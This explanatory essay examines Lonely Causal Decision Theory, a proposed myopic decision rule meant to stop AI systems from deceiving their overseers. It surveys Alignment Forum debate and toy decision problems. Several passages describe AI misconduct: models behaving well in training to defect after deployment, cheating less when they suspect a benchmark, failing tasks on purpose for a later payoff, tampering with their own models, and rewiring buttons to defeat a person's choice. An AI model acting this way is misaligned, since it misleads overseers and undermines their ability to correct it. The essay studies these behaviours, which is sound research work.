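# Lonely Causal Decision Theory as a route to non-deceptive myopic agents

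## Background: deception during training and the idea of a short-sighted agent

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action based on an agent's beliefs and preferences. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an August 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, introduced Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT) as a decision theory for AI systems. An agent that follows LCDT chooses as if its action could not affect any other agent's decisions, or its own later ones. This is meant to leave the agent with no reason to deceive the people who train and oversee it, because it expects to gain nothing from how they respond. LCDT changes one part of causal decision theory, a standard theory of rational choice, and draws on the older idea that a sufficiently short-sighted ("myopic") agent would not bother to deceive.

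### Why good behaviour in training can mislead

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it, over a very large number of attempts, towards whatever scores well. They can observe its behaviour but have to infer its goals, if it has any. Suppose that training has produced a model with a goal nobody intended, and that the model understands that people are watching, that training will alter it if it acts on its goal, and that oversight will be looser after release. For almost any goal, the model then does best by behaving exactly as its developers wish until release and pursuing its own goal afterwards. "Deception" here means behaving well under training or oversight in order to behave otherwise later. A chatbot that merely tells a user something false is not deceptive in this sense.

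One of the test problems in the LCDT post quantifies the incentive to deceive. An agent that acts on its own goal under an overseer gets 1 unit of utility, and its run ends. An agent that does so in deployment, where there is no overseer, gets 4 units. Cooperating during training yields no utility itself but lets the agent get the 4 units later. In the full problem, the agent cannot tell training from deployment. If it could, it would cooperate throughout training and then defect.

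An observer can then learn very little from good behaviour. If an observer gives a 1 in 10 chance that a model is deceptive in this way, and runs a hundred tests that any well-meaning model would pass, the deceptive model would pass them all too. The results are equally likely whether or not the model is deceptive, so by Bayes' rule the observer's estimate should stay at 1 in 10. By contrast, a model that has bad goals but no foresight, and misbehaves in half of all tests, would pass ten in a row less than once in a thousand tries, so testing would expose it quickly. The argument assumes that the deceptive model recognises every test, or behaves well whenever it is unsure. If it sometimes slipped, the test results would give the observer some evidence.

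Several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening, according to pre-release tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often recognise an interaction as an evaluation and say so. Suspecting a test is not itself deception, and it need not change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, though telling it what the evaluation was for did. However, in a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task fell from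 34% to 7% when the prompt included an added line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Deception requires a model to behave differently when it believes someone is checking, and to do so because of what it expects to happen later. The experiment did not test for the second condition.

### Forbidding something broader than deception

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives two reasons to expect that defining deception and training models not to do it will fail. First, a definition that covers every manipulative policy would have to specify in great detail what people really want, which is already most of the alignment problem. Second, even with such a definition, detecting deception may be much harder than deceiving. In the post's example, an AI that paints can find an obscure picture to copy more easily than a judge can establish that its painting is a copy.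 Developers would end up forbidding bad behaviours one at a time as they thought of them, and would miss those too complicated for anybody to think of.

The post therefore proposes to "overapproximate" deception, that is, to find a simpler property that excludes deception along with some harmless conduct. That property is myopia. A myopic agent does the obvious best thing in the moment and does not bide its time. Deception of the kind described above requires an agent to pass up something now for a larger gain later, so a myopic agent never deceives in this way. Myopia also rules out many useful actions, and the authors accept some loss of ability in exchange for excluding deception.

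This tradeoff is worthwhile only if myopia is easier to define precisely than deception, and earlier attempts to define it are not encouraging.

### Ignoring future rewards

One candidate comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. Such an agent usually learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

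where the number γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much the future counts. With γ = 0 (a "discount rate of zero", in the language of this literature) only the present reward is left, and an agent trained on it would seem to have no use for investments of any kind.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, put this to the test. They built a tiny environment on the model of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

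| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting raises the current step's reward by ½ and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −½, so a far-sighted agent cooperates. A myopic agent should defect, and simple learners with γ = 0 did.

The researchers then trained those learners with an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring. Each learner still maximised only its present reward, yet cooperation often became dominant, especially in large populations and with frequent copying. This is partly because the outer loop selects over a longer period than the learners optimise for. Learners that happen to cooperate are better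 off a step later, and the loop copies them.

An outer loop is not strictly necessary, however. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, again with γ = 0. In three of five runs the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. If cooperation and defection were equally common as previous moves, the estimates would be the averages of the two columns above, 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent tends to repeat its moves, so most of the rewards it records for defecting come after an earlier defection (−½), and most of those for cooperating come after earlier cooperation (0). Because the estimates also reflect the previous move in this way, they can end up nearly level, and cooperation persists.

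Rotating the learners through several copies of the environment, so that none received the rewards from its own earlier actions, reduced cooperation to near the baseline in this test. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster and larger drift in users' interests. All these environments are toys, and nothing in them plans or deceives, so they don't show how often a large model would fail in the same way. They do show that γ = 0 is inadequate as a definition of myopia, because it describes the signal a learner receives, and the learner can still behave like an agent that gives up immediate reward for later reward.

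### A fixed horizon, and the button problem

Another candidate lets the agent plan only up to a fixed time horizon. If the horizon is too short, the agent is useless, and if it is too long, the agent has room to deceive. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* says that nobody knows how to estimate the right horizon, which would presumably differ from task to task.

Even a well-chosen horizon might not be enough to prevent deception, as a puzzle about a button shows. In every episode of its training, an agent chooses whether to press the button. Pressing gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. The agent has the shortest possible horizon, caring only about reward in the current episode, so it ought to press. Refraining is analogous to deception because it gives up a small gain now and leaves a later version of the agent better off.

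Now suppose the agent reasons about its predecessor, the version of itself that faced the button one episode ago. The two run nearly the same program, so they tend to choose alike. If the agent presses, its predecessor almost certainly pressed too, and the agent's total for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained too, and the total is 0. An agent persuaded by this reasoning refrains in every episode, as a far-sighted agent would, even though it does not care about the future. This type of reasoning, in which an agent expects similar reasoners to choose as it does, is called superrationality.

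Even a weak correlation between the two versions can make the agent refrain, because the penalty is ten times the reward for pressing. If the probability that the predecessor pressed is *a* given that the agent presses and *b* given that it refrains, then pressing is worth 1 − 10*a* and refraining is worth −10*b*. The agent therefore refrains whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than one tenth.

In a variant of the puzzle that needs no correlation, pressing gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000, and the agent is unsure which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, its expected loss from pressing exceeds the 1 it gains, so it refrains. An agent that is actually at step 5 then spares its successors purely out of self-interest. This uncertainty about one's own position, called anthropic uncertainty in the literature, is directly relevant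 to deception because a model that cannot tell whether it is in training or deployment may behave well in case it is in training.

### Causal diagrams and causal decision theory

In the original button problem, the agent goes wrong, from the designer's point of view, by treating its choice as evidence about a predecessor it can no longer influence. The fault is in its decision theory, not its horizon, which suggests looking for myopia in the decision theory.

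Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to count only what its action brings about. The usual way to make this exact is a causal diagram, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. A node that stands for some agent's choice is a decision node, whether the agent is a human, an AI or the same AI at a later time. To evaluate an action *a*, CDT sets the agent's own decision node *A* to *a* by fiat, deletes the arrows that lead into *A*, and leaves the rest of the diagram as it was. Philosophers and statisticians call this an intervention and write it do(*A* = *a*). The expected utility of the action is

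$$EU(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid do(A = a))\, U(a, x)$$

where *x* runs over all the ways the other variables could turn out and *U* is the agent's utility. CDT picks the action for which this sum is largest.

In the button problem, the program that both versions share has arrows to the predecessor's choice and the agent's own. The intervention deletes the arrow into the agent's choice, so that choice no longer carries any information about the predecessor, who pressed with some probability *p* either way. Pressing is worth 1 − 10*p* and refraining is worth −10*p*, so pressing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, and the superrational argument does not apply.

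CDT is nonetheless a perfectly good long-term planner, and where deception works by ordinary cause and effect, a CDT agent with the wrong goal will deceive. Take an AI that chooses in training between behaving and misbehaving (node *A*), and a human who then decides whether to deploy it (node *H*). Misbehaving is worth 1 to the AI immediately, and deployment is worth 4. The human deploys the AI with probability 0.9 if it behaved and 0.1 if it did not. The diagram has an arrow from *A* to *H* and arrows from both *A* and *H* to the AI's utility. Then

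$$EU(\text{behave}) = 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$$

$$EU(\text{misbehave}) = 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.4$$

and the AI behaves. All of the advantage of behaving passes through *H*, a human's decision, and it is the arrow into that node that LCDT removes before it does the same sum.

### HCH

The test problems for LCDT also draw on an idealised process called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Pace records in *Humans Consulting HCH* that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it first. In HCH, a human, Hugh, has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore give part of a hard question to a simulated copy of himself, who can give part of that to another copy, and so on. The definition fixes an answer only if the chain stops somewhere, because if every copy passes its question along unchanged, any answer is consistent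 with it. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of iterated amplification, a proposal to build capable AI by repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has the help of earlier versions of the model. HCH is roughly what that procedure would approach if every step went perfectly.

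## How LCDT decides, and the case for it

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger wrote *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, according to the reference list of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They defended it at length in the comments below it, where Joe Collman was the most persistent critic. They argue for LCDT by comparing what an LCDT agent and a CDT agent would do in a set of small decision problems. Some test for deception, and the others test whether the agent can still do anything useful.

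### The rule

An LCDT agent makes a decision in four steps:

1. It takes a causal diagram of the decision, with every decision node labelled as such.
2. It traces every path of arrows from its own action to another decision node, including its own later decisions, and deletes the last arrow on each path.
3. It gives each decision node that has lost an arrow a fixed probability distribution, worked out from a prior over its own action.
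4. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility in the altered diagram.

The second step deletes the last arrow on each path, so the agent can still foresee the physical effects of its actions. If it sends someone an email, it expects the email to arrive but not to change what the recipient does. Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, notes that counterfactual oracles, another design meant to keep an AI from steering people, can be described as deleting the first arrow on such a path.

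The third step is necessary because the recipient's decision really does depend on the agent's action, so with the arrow gone the diagram no longer specifies how the recipient will decide. The agent fills the gap with an average. If *D* is the cut decision, *a′* runs over the actions the agent might take, and π(*a′*) is the prior probability that it takes each one, then

$$P'(D = d) = \sum_{a'} P(D = d \mid do(A = a'))\, \pi(a')$$

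If *D* also has causes that the agent cannot affect, the agent does this averaging separately for each of their values, so *D* still responds to them. Shimi describes the intuition as a belief that the human already has some expectation of what the agent will do, and that nothing the agent does can change that expectation.

The last step is ordinary CDT, but the altered diagram can lead to a different choice. In the earlier example of an AI awaiting deployment, where misbehaving was worth 1, deployment was worth 4 and good behaviour raised the chance of deployment from 0.1 to 0.9, a CDT agent behaved. Suppose an LCDT agent's prior gives equal probability to behaving and misbehaving. It then puts the probability of deployment at ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, whatever it does, and

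$$EU(\text{behave}) = 0.5 \times 4 = 2$$

$$EU(\text{misbehave}) = 1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$$

The LCDT agent misbehaves in front of the people deciding whether to deploy it. A different prior would change both totals by the same amount, so misbehaving would still be better by 1.

### Where the prior matters

Shimi and Hubinger admit in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that they do not know how an agent should compute the prior over its own action, but they find that the choice of prior makes no difference in their test problems. It can matter only if the agent's action affects some later variable by a path with no other agent on it, and an agent further downstream also affects that variable. Even then it may not matter. Both conditions hold in the deployment example, but the prior makes no difference there because the two effects on utility add up.

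They give the example of an agent that might begin building a paperclip factory and leave its later self to finish it. Laying the foundations reduces utility by 1, a finished factory adds 10, and the later self will finish the factory if and only if the foundations are there. Because the agent has cut the arrow from its action to its later self's decision, it cannot count on influencing that decision. By the formula above, its estimate of the chance that its later self will continue is the prior probability that it lays the foundations now. It therefore lays them if that probability is above 1 in 10, so whether it starts the factory depends on how likely it already thought it was to do so.

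The choice of prior determines how much long-term planning the agent can do. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that an agent would never begin a multi-step plan if its prior had it doing nothing after the present moment, but would if it expected to keep deciding in much the same way. Holtman observed that the definition leaves open whether the prior may take account of events before the decision, but did not consider this a defect. Holtman suggested that designers could tune the prior, giving up some ability to plan in return for stronger suppression of manipulation.

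### Learning is unaffected

The cut applies only when the agent is deciding. Its world model still includes the influence its actions have on people, and it can keep improving that model from experience. If it learns that people stop trusting an AI that misbehaves, it adds this to the world model. To decide, the agent builds a causal diagram from the world model, makes the cut in that diagram, and chooses an action.

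Shimi and Hubinger count this as a reason to think LCDT agents could compete with other AI systems, since an agent that permanently believed it had no effect on anyone would predict the world badly. It also bears on whether an intelligent agent would notice the missing arrows and restore them. Hubinger answers that an LCDT agent should be well aware that its actions affect others and simply not care. Shimi answers that the knowledge that would reveal the missing arrows is in the world model, which the agent does not consult again after drawing the diagram.

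Holtman described an LCDT agent as having two models, an accurate one and a "planning world" that is wrong on purpose. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real one. Collman doubted that the planning world always makes sense, since an agent could burn someone's kite and still predict that the person will fly it.

### Imitation

In the simplest test problem, a human and an agent each choose one of two actions, and the agent gets 1 unit of utility if the choices match. The agent knows that the human chooses the first action with probability ¼ and the second with probability ¾. The agent's expected utility is therefore ¼ for the first action and ¾ for the second, so a CDT agent chooses the second.

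When an agent's action has no effect on a human's choice, LCDT has no causal link to cut, even though the choice is a decision node. LCDT stops an agent from counting on its influence over people, but the agent can still predict them. Shimi and Hubinger's main proposal for using such an agent, to have it imitate HCH, relies on this ability to predict.

### Iterated imitation

The next problem repeats the first over *n* rounds and adds a reason to fail on purpose. In each of the first *n* − 1 rounds, the agent knows exactly what the human will do and gets 1 for matching it. What happens in the last round depends on the agent's record. If the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, the human copies whatever the agent does. Otherwise the human chooses at random. Let a match in the last round be worth *R*. Then

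$$EU(\text{match throughout}) = (n - 1) + \frac{R}{2}$$

$$EU(\text{fail until the last round}) = R$$

Failing in only some of the early rounds loses utility and gains nothing, so a CDT agent fails in all of them if *R* is greater than 2(*n* − 1). With 11 rounds and *R* = 30, for example, matching throughout is worth 10 + 15 = 25 and deliberate failure is worth 30. The agent therefore gives ten answers it knows to be wrong. Anyone watching those rounds would conclude that it could not predict the human or did not want to match.

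In each of the first ten rounds, an LCDT agent deletes the arrows from its present action to the human's final choice and to its own later choices. In the resulting model, the action affects only the 1 unit for matching now, so the agent matches however large *R* is. In the last round the human chooses at random, so both actions are equally good. With these numbers, the agent's expected total is 25, which is 5 units less than it would get without the rule.

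### The deception problem

In Shimi and Hubinger's "(N,M)-deception problem", an agent passes through *N* training nodes, each with an overseer, and then *M* deployment nodes without one. Defecting ends the run, with a payoff of 1 in training and 4 in deployment. Cooperating takes the agent to the next node, or gives it nothing if there are no more. The agent forgets each node as it leaves and cannot tell where it is, so it has to defect with the same probability, *d*, at every node.

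With one node of each kind, the agent gets 1 if it defects at the first, and 4 if it cooperates at the first and defects at the second:

$$EU(d) = d \times 1 + (1 - d) \times d \times 4 = 5d - 4d^2$$

This is largest at *d* = 5/8, where it is about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting and 0 for always cooperating. An agent following the best plan would cooperate 3 times in 8, in the hope that it had already reached deployment or soon would.

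*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* puts the CDT agent's probability of defecting at ⅓ instead. That figure fits the older puzzle the problem is based on, in which an absent-minded driver reaches one of two identical exits and cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. In Futility Closet's *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox* (2016), the first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving straight on 1. A driver who exits with probability *d* has an expected payoff of 4*d*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)², which is largest at *d* = ⅓. The deception problem has different payoffs, so the ⅓ does not apply to it, but a CDT agent would still sometimes cooperate.

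The same calculation works for any number of nodes. If *c* = 1 − *d* is the probability of cooperating at each node, the expected utility is 1 + 3*c*ᴺ − 4*c*ᴺ⁺ᴹ, which is largest when

$$c^M = \frac{3N}{4(N + M)}$$

| Training nodes | Deployment nodes | Best probability of defecting at each node | Chance of reaching deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.3% | 37.5% |
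| 10 | 100 | 2.6% | 76% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8% | 2% |

Shimi and Hubinger suggest that a CDT agent's probability of defecting might approach 1 if deployment nodes far outnumbered training nodes. For an agent following the best plan, the probability falls instead, because more deployment nodes mean more chances to defect safely later, so the agent can be more patient. The probability is never higher than 5/8, its value in the smallest case.

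These figures are based on the assumption that a CDT agent would act on the plan that looks best in advance, which is open to question. If the driver cannot randomise, the best plan is never to exit, since always exiting means taking the worthless first exit. But a driver who reaches an exit and thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second will expect ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 from exiting, twice the value of going straight on. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, the economists who devised the puzzle, saw a paradox here. In *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox* (1997), they explain that they originally aimed to expose problems in the usual way of modelling decisions with imperfect memory. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when driving, but that the two do not conflict.

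An LCDT agent avoids the difficulty. In training, its action affects the result through the overseer. LCDT treats the overseer's node as a decision and cuts the agent's link to it, so the agent expects the same result whether it defects or cooperates. In deployment there is no overseer, and defecting gets it 4. With one node of each kind, if the agent thinks it is in training with probability *t*, defecting is better by 4(1 − *t*). It therefore defects if it thinks there is any chance it has been deployed. Since its first node is a training node, the first overseer stops it.

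The agent's uncertainty about whether it is in training produces this result. An LCDT agent that was sure it was in training would be indifferent, and its behaviour would depend on how it broke ties. Collman made a related point in the comments, that an agent that thinks it cannot influence its overseer has no reason either to hide what it wants or to reveal it. The deployment example was more favourable because misbehaving there brought an immediate gain that did not depend on any human, so an LCDT agent would have misbehaved even if it had known it was in training.

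Shimi and Hubinger want the agent in this problem to defect, though they agree that a truly aligned AI would always cooperate. This agent gains only by defecting, so it would cooperate in training only to get something better later. Given that its incentives are bad, they would rather it act on them at once, where its developers can see.

### Self-modification

A myopic agent would be of little use if it chose to become non-myopic. Several of the test problems therefore have a second version, in which the agent can first choose the algorithm it will later use to act.

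In the imitation problem, a CDT agent has no reason to change its decision algorithm, because its later self will already choose the best action by CDT's standards. But if the agent is imitating HCH and can also alter its internal model of the humans in HCH, it will tamper with that model. It gets utility for matching the model, and a model that always gives the same answer is easy to match. The agent's answers then have nothing to do with what HCH would say.

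For an LCDT agent, every arrow from the self-modification decision leads to another decision node, either the agent's own later choice or one of the simulated humans. The agent cuts all these arrows, so it is indifferent to whether it modifies itself. Shimi and Hubinger think it natural to assume that an indifferent agent will do nothing, since that takes the least effort. Hubinger adds that an agent that has begun to use LCDT should never stop, because it would believe that no self-modification could achieve anything.

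This is weaker than a preference for staying the same. If rewriting itself brought some small benefit in another way, an LCDT agent would have no reason not to do it. Holtman also could not see how to extend these diagrams to an agent that makes many decisions over time, which usually takes a much larger diagram.

### Variants that the authors rejected

Shimi and Hubinger had planned to present a range of myopic decision theories, but settled on LCDT when it did better than the rest. The variants show what goes wrong when a theory cuts fewer or more causal links than LCDT does.

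LCDT[N] cuts off the agent's influence only after that influence has passed through N decision nodes. LCDT[0] is LCDT, and as N grows the rule approaches CDT. The authors had hoped that an intermediate N would be a useful compromise, but N = 1 already brings back most of CDT's faults. The agent fails on purpose in iterated imitation, sometimes cooperates in the deception problem because it expects to affect the overseer, and modifies itself in every problem that allows it except plain imitation.

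Unlike LCDT, symmetric CDT removes the links between other agents as well as those from the agent to them. An agent using it reasons as though everyone else also believed that they influenced nobody. Such an agent could not predict HCH, which consists entirely of people acting on one another's answers.

The other two variants replace the prior with a worst-case assumption. Under Nash LCDT, the agent makes the usual cut and assumes that the agents it has cut off will do whatever is worst for it. If it gains by matching someone's choice, the worst that person can do is choose evenly at random, which leaves the agent with no reason to prefer either action. This happens in several of the test problems. Nash CDT makes no cut, so the agent expects others to watch what it does and then respond as harmfully as they can. The people who proposed it judged it to have the same problems as Nash LCDT,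 if not more.

### What the rule is for

Collman suggested in the comments that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its future self will produce the same output either way. Hubinger accepted this. LCDT is not meant to make an agent's goals good, and an agent inclined to delete itself would do so in training, where its developers could see the problem and correct it.

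Hubinger wants the agent to misbehave in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training. Read literally, this is more than a decision theory can guarantee, because even a non-deceptive agent may meet situations in deployment that its training never covered. LCDT is meant to prevent mismatches caused by deception. Hubinger argues that developers could then adjust the agent until it did the right thing in training, and would not find out after deployment that it had been deceiving them.

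## Whether the rule is coherent and removes deception

### A false belief or an unusual goal

An LCDT agent makes decisions using a causal diagram that leaves out real effects of its actions. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Steven Byrnes doubted that a capable agent would accept this. He thinks of causality as part of the world model, not a separate layer on top of it. On this view, an agent that could work out a causal picture of the world could use the same reasoning to see that the arrows LCDT deleted belong in the diagram.

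Shimi replied that the decision step never uses the knowledge that would reveal the cut. This works if designers build the AI in two parts and nothing leaks from the world model into the decision, but Byrnes had objected that a learned model may not separate cleanly into those parts. Hubinger's reply does not require the separation, because on his account the agent knows about its influence and does not care about it.

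Another commenter expected the rule to fail once the agent was intelligent enough. Such an agent might notice that when agents much like itself did X, humans did Y in 90% of cases, and then value X at 0.9 times the value of Y, even if that seemed odd to an agent with no influence over humans. Someone replied in the thread that this describes a faulty implementation, because the cut would keep a true LCDT agent from using the statistic when it decides.

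Ordinary CDT also ignores some of what an agent knows. In a standard puzzle, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself does no harm. A CDT agent that enjoys smoking will smoke, even though its choice is evidence that it has the lesion, because smoking does not cause the lesion. Byrnes suggested that an LCDT agent treats people's reactions in the same way, as correlated with its action but not caused by it. But the smoker's causal diagram is correct, while Byrnes called the LCDT agent's "wildly implausible".

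A later explanatory post, written under Hubinger's mentorship, argued that LCDT is better understood as describing what an agent wants than what it believes. As a belief, LCDT would be like building 2 + 2 = 5 into an AI, and no goal-directed agent would keep it. As a goal, it means wanting a high reward but not through other agents, much as a person may want to do good but refuse to kill for it. Learning more about the world would not remove that refusal.

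The formula is the same on either reading. If the agent's action *A* affects one other decision *D*, which has no other causes, LCDT gives each action *a* the score

$$V(a) = \sum_d P'(D = d)\; E[U \mid do(A = a),\, do(D = d)]$$

where *P′* is the fixed distribution that replaces the deleted arrow. If *P′* is a forecast of *D*, it is a bad one, and evidence ought to correct it. If it is a set of weights in a scoring rule, the agent can have a separate and accurate forecast of *D*. Learning more about people may then change the weights, but it gives the agent no reason to let them depend on *a*.

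This is a good answer to Byrnes, though the explanatory post raised the worry that mixing goals and beliefs this way might only make failures harder to see. The answer also doesn't change the formula, which still combines each action with decisions that people might be unable to make once that action is taken.

### The burning kite

Byrnes asked how an LCDT agent could treat a human's decision as independent of its own when its action changes what the human can do. Collman illustrated this with a human flying a kite and an agent that can either remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The human can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. If the agent burns the kite, the human can only gesticulate angrily.

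Suppose the agent's prior gives a 10% probability to burning the kite. It then gives the human a 0.9 chance of having all three options and a 0.1 chance of having only angry gestures. If the human would choose evenly among the three, the chance that the human goes on flying the kite is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.6$$

Under LCDT, the agent's prediction about the human cannot change with the agent's own action. When it considers burning the kite, it must still predict a 60% chance that the human will be flying it afterwards. It must therefore think either that burning the kite will do nothing, or that the kite is almost certainly gone and the human is probably still flying it.

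Collman accepted that an agent can consistently suppose that people ignore what it does, since this only requires a strange assumption about how they think. But supposing that people have options they don't have makes the agent's picture of the world contradictory. The problem extends beyond kites because nearly any action with consequences changes what somebody can do later, so an agent that consistently believed it influenced nobody would have to believe it influenced almost nothing.

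Shimi argued that the model is not incoherent, because the agent replaces the human's distribution when it deletes the arrow. Collman asked for an example in which an LCDT agent changes a human's options and still draws sensible conclusions about the result. Shimi answered that there is none, and that an agent imitating HCH does not need to change anyone's options. Collman replied that anything the agent does will change them at least slightly. Hubinger accepted the inconsistency and asked what harm it would do, given that it arises only at the moment of decision and does not affect learning.

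Koen Holtman answered that the harm is hard to predict. Holtman pictured the human in the agent's model miming, perhaps holding a string with no kite on the end. The causal model would still score every possible action, but the scores might be worthless, especially if the model had to predict outcomes in situations unlike any in its training data. The agent could then do something useless or even dangerous. Holtman added that some inaccuracy is deliberate, since a well-chosen error can remove a dangerous incentive and leave the agent otherwise good at its job.

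Collman agreed that the model is internally consistent. By "incoherent" Collman meant that it corresponds to no possible state of the real world, because different parts of it give different probabilities that the kite exists. The dispute is therefore about whether the agent's choices would make enough sense for anyone to rely on them. Nobody in the exchange claimed that the kite gives an agent a reason to deceive.

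### How the drawing changes the decision

The score also depends on how someone draws the diagram. Collman gave two ways to represent the kite. In the first, the kite exists if and only if the agent did not burn it, and in the second, if and only if the human can fly it. In the real world these conditions are equivalent. After the cut, burning the kite destroys it in the first diagram but not in the second, where its existence depends on a fact about the human that the agent cannot affect.

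The agent that deletes itself to free up memory has the same problem. Suppose that free memory is worth 1, that the future self would do work worth 10, and that the agent's prior gives a 1% probability to deletion. A CDT agent gets 1 from deleting itself and 10 from carrying on, so it carries on. An LCDT agent counts on 99% of the value of the future work whatever it does. If the diagram has an arrow straight from deletion to free memory, then

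$$V(\text{delete}) = 1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$$

$$V(\text{carry on}) = 0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$$

and the agent deletes itself. If the arrow goes instead through the memory that the future self takes up, and the diagram counts this as part of the future self, the agent deletes that arrow too. Both options are then worth 9.91, the extra 0.01 being the 1% chance of free memory, and deletion has no advantage.

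Hubinger's defence, that developers would see such behaviour in training and correct it, still applies here. But if a change in how the AI represented its own memory could bring the behaviour back, developers would have trouble predicting it or knowing whether a correction would last.

Collman's proposed repair is to route as much causal influence as possible through agents. Directly after the LCDT agent's action, the diagram would have a node representing a prediction of what other agents will be able to do. LCDT would treat this node as part of an agent and cut the arrow into it. The LCDT agent would then infer everything else, including whether the kite exists, from the node. The node has to be a prediction because the human may not fly the kite for another two months, and an ordinary causal diagram cannot have an arrow going backwards in time.

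The repaired agent has a consistent model of the world in which its attempt to burn the kite fails, but it also expects most of its other actions to fail. Collman was unsure whether it could still do anything useful, and did not think the repair would prevent harmful side effects. An agent that expects its match to have no effect on the kite has no reason to avoid striking the match. More generally, Collman expected an LCDT agent to accept any amount of harm that reached people through their decisions in return for a tiny gain elsewhere.

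### Counterfactual planning

Holtman's idea of a planning world that is wrong on purpose comes from counterfactual planning, a family of designs that Holtman had worked on and that includes LCDT. Holtman also connected LCDT with work by Everitt and colleagues on causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions and utility along with the surrounding causes and effects. In that work's terms, LCDT removes the agent's "instrumental control incentive" over later decisions, meaning its reason to control them as a means to something else it wants.

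Holtman's main examples instead leave the model's physical world as it is and change the software that the model shows running on the agent's own computer. A computer running different software could exist, unlike a person flying a burnt kite. Collman suggested that counterfactual planners therefore plan in a coherent world and LCDT agents in an incoherent one. Holtman agreed, provided that coherence is treated as a matter of degree.

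However, a coherent model does not guarantee honesty. Holtman warned that deceiving someone may still be the best strategy in the altered world, and so the best action for the agent to take in the real one. The same may be true of an LCDT agent, because the cut removes only one way of benefiting from another person's decision.

### Rewired buttons

Collman found a way for an LCDT agent to defeat a person's choice without influencing it. The person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wires so that each button does what the other used to do. The agent believes that the swap doesn't affect which button the person will press, but it can still use the swap to change what the press will do, because LCDT leaves that causal link in place.

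Suppose the person will press button A with probability 0.9, and the agent gets 1 unit of utility if the original effect of button B occurs. The agent's expected utility is 0.1 if it leaves the wires alone and 0.9 if it swaps them, so it swaps them. It can do the same with any decision that it can predict and whose effects it can alter. Collman said that to rule this out, the agent would have to believe that it influences neither other agents' decisions nor the impact of those decisions.

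Shimi had not thought of this case, and at first called it open misbehaviour rather than deception. The agent expects nothing to come of the reactions of anyone who sees it at the wires, so it would not hide what it was doing. Collman agreed that it would not try to hide, but thought it would not try to be seen either. Shimi is right in the narrow sense of deception used here, because the agent is not behaving well now in order to behave badly later, though the person at the buttons has still been misled.

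Collman's more serious worry was that if developers correct every instance of rewiring they notice, training will leave them with an agent that rewires things only in ways they don't notice. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to conceal anything. Selection by an outer loop had a similar effect on the myopic learners that Krueger and colleagues trained. Shimi acknowledged that LCDT does not settle what developers should do when they catch an agent misbehaving.

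The stronger condition would be hard to adopt, because the imitation problem has the same structure as the buttons. The agent cares whether its answer matches a person's, and its action and the person's decision jointly determine this, just as they jointly determine what the button does. A rule that stopped the agent from affecting any result of a person's decision would therefore stop it from trying to match the person's answer. Hubinger relies on this kind of influence to explain how an LCDT agent could imitate HCH.

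### The paperclip factory and the word "myopia"

An LCDT agent can also make long-term plans. For example, it will lay the foundations of a paperclip factory if it already thinks its later self is likely enough to continue the project. Shimi and Hubinger describe this as an acausal way for the agent to work with its later self, because it leaves the world in a convenient state for that self.

Shimi and Hubinger suggest that the first step in ruling out such plans is to identify the priors that allow them. A prior based on the agent's own past behavior could be self-confirming. An agent that had laid foundations in most similar cases would expect to do so again and therefore would, while one that had never laid any would expect not to and so would never start.

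A long plan of this kind need not involve deception. The agent could work on its factory for years without trying to hide it, because it expects no benefit from keeping people ignorant. For the same reason, people's objections would not make it stop.

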